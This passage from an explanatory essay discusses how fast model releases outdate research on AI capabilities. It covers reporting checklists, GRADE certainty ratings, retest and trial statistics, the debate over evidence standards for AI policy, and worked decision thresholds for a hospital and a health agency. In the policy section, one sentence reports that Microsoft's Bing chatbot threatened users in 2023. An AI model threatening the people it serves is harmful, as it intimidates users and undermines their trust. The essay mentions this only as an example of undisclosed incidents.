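| Effects on people and institutions | Trust, learning, workflow | Often slower | Check whether the effect depends on how good the model is |

A single model release can make a capability claim out of date. Iacono cites OpenAI figures in which GPT-5.6 scored 5.8 to 15.1 points higher than GPT-5.5 on four tests.

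Nobody has tested the scheme, so two reviewers might sort the same claims differently. The last category looks especially doubtful. METR's developer trials measured an effect on people's work, but the estimate for returning developers changed from a slowdown in one trial to a speed-up in the next, possibly because the models had improved. The developers' tendency to overestimate how much AI helped them may last longer.

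Cochrane and many medical guideline panels use GRADE to rate the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and reviewers lower the rating for risk of bias, inconsistent results, imprecision, publication bias or *indirectness*, which means that the patients, treatment, comparison or outcomes in the studies differ from those in the decision the evidence is meant to inform. A study of AI diagnosis can differ in all four ways if it tests an old model on written cases instead of patients, compares it with trainees instead of specialists, and measures exam accuracy instead of recovery.

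GRADE doesn't specify how old a model must be before its results count as indirect evidence, so reviewers have to judge this themselves, and Iacono's categories could help. They should also consider the direction of the claim. An old model's success is usually a lower bound on what later models can do. Several good studies in which GPT-4 matched doctors on written cases might therefore be moderate-certainty evidence that current models do *at least* as well on such cases, but they would be very weak evidence that current models do no better. A single rating for "AI compared with doctors" wouldn't show this difference.

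### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is better reporting. Gringras and Salahshoor propose VERSIO-AI, a 13-item checklist for papers that test existing language models. A journal could require the three core items before sending a paper to reviewers: the exact model version, whether the paper claims to describe the frontier or some lesser system, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these three items would take about two sentences in the methods section.

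The proposal isn't finished. The paper and the detailed specification that accompanies the checklist give different rules, and the team hasn't yet reconciled them. The specification would have journals reject papers that omit the model version or the test date. The final rule should include the test date, because developers change the models behind names like "ChatGPT".

Medicine has several reporting standards, including CONSORT-AI for trials, STARD-AI for diagnostic accuracy and TRIPOD-LLM for prediction models. According to Gringras and Salahshoor, none of them covers the most common kind of study, in which researchers give an existing model a set of tasks. Having a standard also doesn't ensure that researchers follow it. Under CONSORT-AI, trials should report the model version, yet Bin Tareaf and colleagues found a version in the titles or abstracts of only half of the randomised trials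 that named a model, compared with 83% of comparative evaluations. Some of the other trials may give it in the full text. Ko and colleagues, whom Gringras and Salahshoor cite, checked 159 papers from leading medical journals and found the model version in 97%, but the date of the queries in only 51%.

Putting a date on a conclusion takes no extra work. Iacono recommends writing that a particular version, run on a particular date, achieved a particular score, rather than writing that "LLMs achieve" it. Iacono also suggests that when a journal accepts a paper, a short note should list the models released since the tests and the conclusions they might affect. This would prevent some misquotation, but it wouldn't show how the new models perform.

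Retests triggered by new releases could show when an old accuracy figure no longer applies. Rerunning a whole study after every release would be expensive, so Iacono suggests choosing a small set of important cases in advance and giving only those to the new model. If a new model gets 40 of 50 cases right, its true accuracy is probably between about 69% and 91%. That range is narrow enough to show that an old figure of 60% is out of date, but too wide to provide a new figure.

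A retest can mislead if it includes only cases that the old model failed, because some of those failures were bad luck. Suppose the old model failed 40 cases, and it has a 50% chance of getting each of 20 of them right on any attempt but always fails the other 20. On a second attempt, it would get about 10 of the 40 right, so a new model that also got 10 right would seem like an improvement when it was no better. Researchers can avoid this by running both models again on the same cases, if the old model is still available, or by also including cases the old model got right. Whether a small retest predicts the result of a full one is unknown.

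Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest the more ambitious remedy of treating the model as a replaceable part of a trial instead of the thing under study, but they don't work out a design. A hospital could randomly assign patients to care with or without an AI assistant and switch to a new model whenever one passed a fixed safety test. The trial would show whether a policy of using the newest approved model helps patients, and that result might still apply after any one model is replaced.

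A trial that changes models partway through gives less certainty about each version. With n patients split equally between two groups, the standard error of the effect is roughly 2/√n standard deviations. For 1,200 patients, the margin of error is ±0.11. If three models each served for a third of the trial, the margin for each would be ±0.20. The analyst would have to compare each model's patients only with control patients from the same period, because other parts of their care might have changed between periods. If one of the three models caused harm, the harm might not show in the overall average.

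Funded access to current models would help researchers who test old models because they can't afford new ones. Gringras and Salahshoor suggest that funders pay for this access and require full reporting in return. They don't know how often cost determines the choice of model, and they don't estimate how much the funding would narrow the gap between the models tested and current ones. Developers could also provide free access, but then researchers would depend on the companies whose products they evaluate.

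### Acting before the evidence is strong

Even with these remedies, strong evidence will often arrive after a government has to decide. In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Supporters and critics disagreed about how much evidence such a law needs.

*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) argues that "highly committal policy" should meet a high standard of evidence, because a major law may do more harm than good if legislators don't understand the risk it addresses. The paper calls for researchers to measure marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to existing technology such as search engines. It doesn't recommend simply waiting, and also calls for transparency, early-warning tests, reports of real-world harm, and a blueprint that sets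 out in advance how governments should respond if a particular capability or harm appears.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that setting too high a standard of evidence makes good evidence harder to get. Companies choose what to disclose. For example, Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users in 2023. This resembles publication bias, except that the missing results may never have left the company. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have never happened.

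Casper and colleagues point to the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on the tenth. If a system has had no failures in n independent attempts, the highest failure rate that fits the data at the 95% level is

1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For nine attempts this is 28%, so the record was compatible with a disaster rate of more than one flight in four. A finding of "no evidence of harm" means little unless there were enough observations to detect harm.

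Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with campaigns by the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to delay regulation. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it doesn't settle the argument. By 1965, researchers had strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer, and the industry denied it, whereas the evidence for many of the most severe risks from AI is thin. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 people who wrote the 2024 article had industry affiliations that it didn't disclose. That is a reason to read the article carefully, but its argument could still be right.

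Casper and colleagues' most useful point is the distinction between substantive and process rules. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a certain use. Process rules limit how developers do it, such as by requiring them to register large models, assess risks or report incidents. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason not to postpone process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such process rules.

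The two sides agree more than their papers' titles suggest. Both see value in a registry of capable models and in incident reports. They disagree more clearly about thresholds based on the computing power used to train a model. Bommasani and colleagues see no solid evidence for the numbers in current laws. Casper and colleagues agree that computing power is a poor measure of risk, but consider it good enough for deciding who has to register, since a mistake would only mean some extra paperwork for a company.

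Casper and colleagues are probably right about registration, but they don't estimate what all 15 measures would cost a small developer. They also call the milestones in the 2024 article "unworkably vague". The blueprint is still a good idea for a technology that changes this quickly, because people who disagree about when a capability will appear can agree on what to do if it does. To be workable, it would have to name the test and score that trigger each response, and the test would have to be applied to the best available model, because an average over published studies could stay below the trigger score long after the best model had passed it.

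### Updating advice between editions

Governments also need summaries that don't go out of date between editions. The first International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, appeared in January 2025. At the rate of progress that Gringras and Salahshoor measured, the best available model's score would have risen by about 13 ECI points by the next edition, 13 months later. That is about 1.7 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5.

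In *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain that the International AI Safety Report publishes shorter Key Updates between editions because AI is advancing so quickly. Two came out in 2025. The *Second Key Update* (2025), published in November, covers technical safeguards and risk management. An advisory panel with representatives of 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD gave technical feedback on it, but neither the panel nor the report endorses any particular policy.

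A Key Update is less work than a new edition because it covers only selected topics, but the topics it leaves out continue to go out of date. Each section of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists what has changed since the previous edition and where evidence is missing. The list of gaps is especially useful to governments because it helps them distinguish questions that researchers studied without finding anything from questions nobody has studied.

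### Two decisions from the same six studies

Even a current summary can't suit every decision. Suppose the six invented studies of AI and experts all tested how well models interpret microbiology results. A hospital wants to buy a diagnostic tool built on the middle generation of models. A public health agency worries that the same skill could help an untrained person work with dangerous organisms, and must decide whether to prepare before the next generation arrives.

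Both can use the same rule. If p is the probability that acting is right, they should act when

p > F / (F + M)

where F is the cost of acting when they shouldn't have, and M is the cost of failing to act when they should have. If the hospital buys a bad tool, patients get wrong diagnoses. If it turns down a good one, it keeps its current specialists a little longer. If the agency prepares for a threat that doesn't appear, it wastes some money, but being unprepared could cost many lives. With invented costs, the decisions look like this:

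| | Hospital | Agency |
|---|---|---|
| What would justify acting | The tool is at most 0.2 standard deviations worse than experts here | The next generation beats experts by at least 1.2 |
| Costs, F and M | 9 and 1 | 1 and 19 |
| Probability needed | 90% | 5% |
| Relevant results | The two studies of this version | The trend up to the newest models |
| Estimated probability | 80% to 99.8% | 8% to 35% |

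The hospital's estimate depends on how much the tool's performance varies between hospitals (τ). The two studies of this version average 0.10. If there is no real variation, the tool is almost certainly good enough. If τ is 0.28, which the six studies can't rule out, the probability that it is good enough is only about 80%, and the hospital shouldn't buy yet but could first test the tool on its own cases. If that test also gave 0.10, with a standard error of 0.15, the probability would rise to about 98%.

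The agency's estimate is 15% with the straight-line forecast, 35% if the straight line also allows for other differences between studies, and 8% with the random walk. All three are above 5%, so the agency should prepare without waiting to learn which forecast is best. If it had used the pooled average of 0.13 and treated the next generation as one more study from the same bell curve, it would have estimated about 0.6% and done nothing.

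These calculations assume that the danger begins at an advantage of 1.2 on test questions. Test results are very indirect evidence of that danger, since working safely with organisms takes practical skill that a written test doesn't measure. The agency can tolerate this weakness more easily than the hospital could because the agency needs much less certainty before acting.

The hospital and the agency should also worry about different gaps in the evidence. If developers publish only successes, the hospital will overestimate the tool, so it needs to know about every failure. The agency should worry more about successes that companies keep secret, because one confirmed success by one model may be enough to justify preparing, even if 20 other models failed. The hospital should test the tool with the settings its staff will use, while the agency should test models with the best tools and instructions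 that a determined person could give them.

The same evidence can also justify one response but not another. Suppose the agency is considering a ban on the next generation of models, and a needless ban would do as much harm as being unprepared. The agency would then need a probability above 50% to justify the ban, and none of the forecasts is that high. This fits both sides of the policy debate, because strong evidence is needed for commitments that would do a lot of harm if they proved needless, but not for precautions that would do little.

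Governments also have options between preparing and banning. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #77* that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The public release followed on 9 July 2026. A short delay like this has drawbacks, but it allows tests of the model that the decision is about, as the hospital's own test would.
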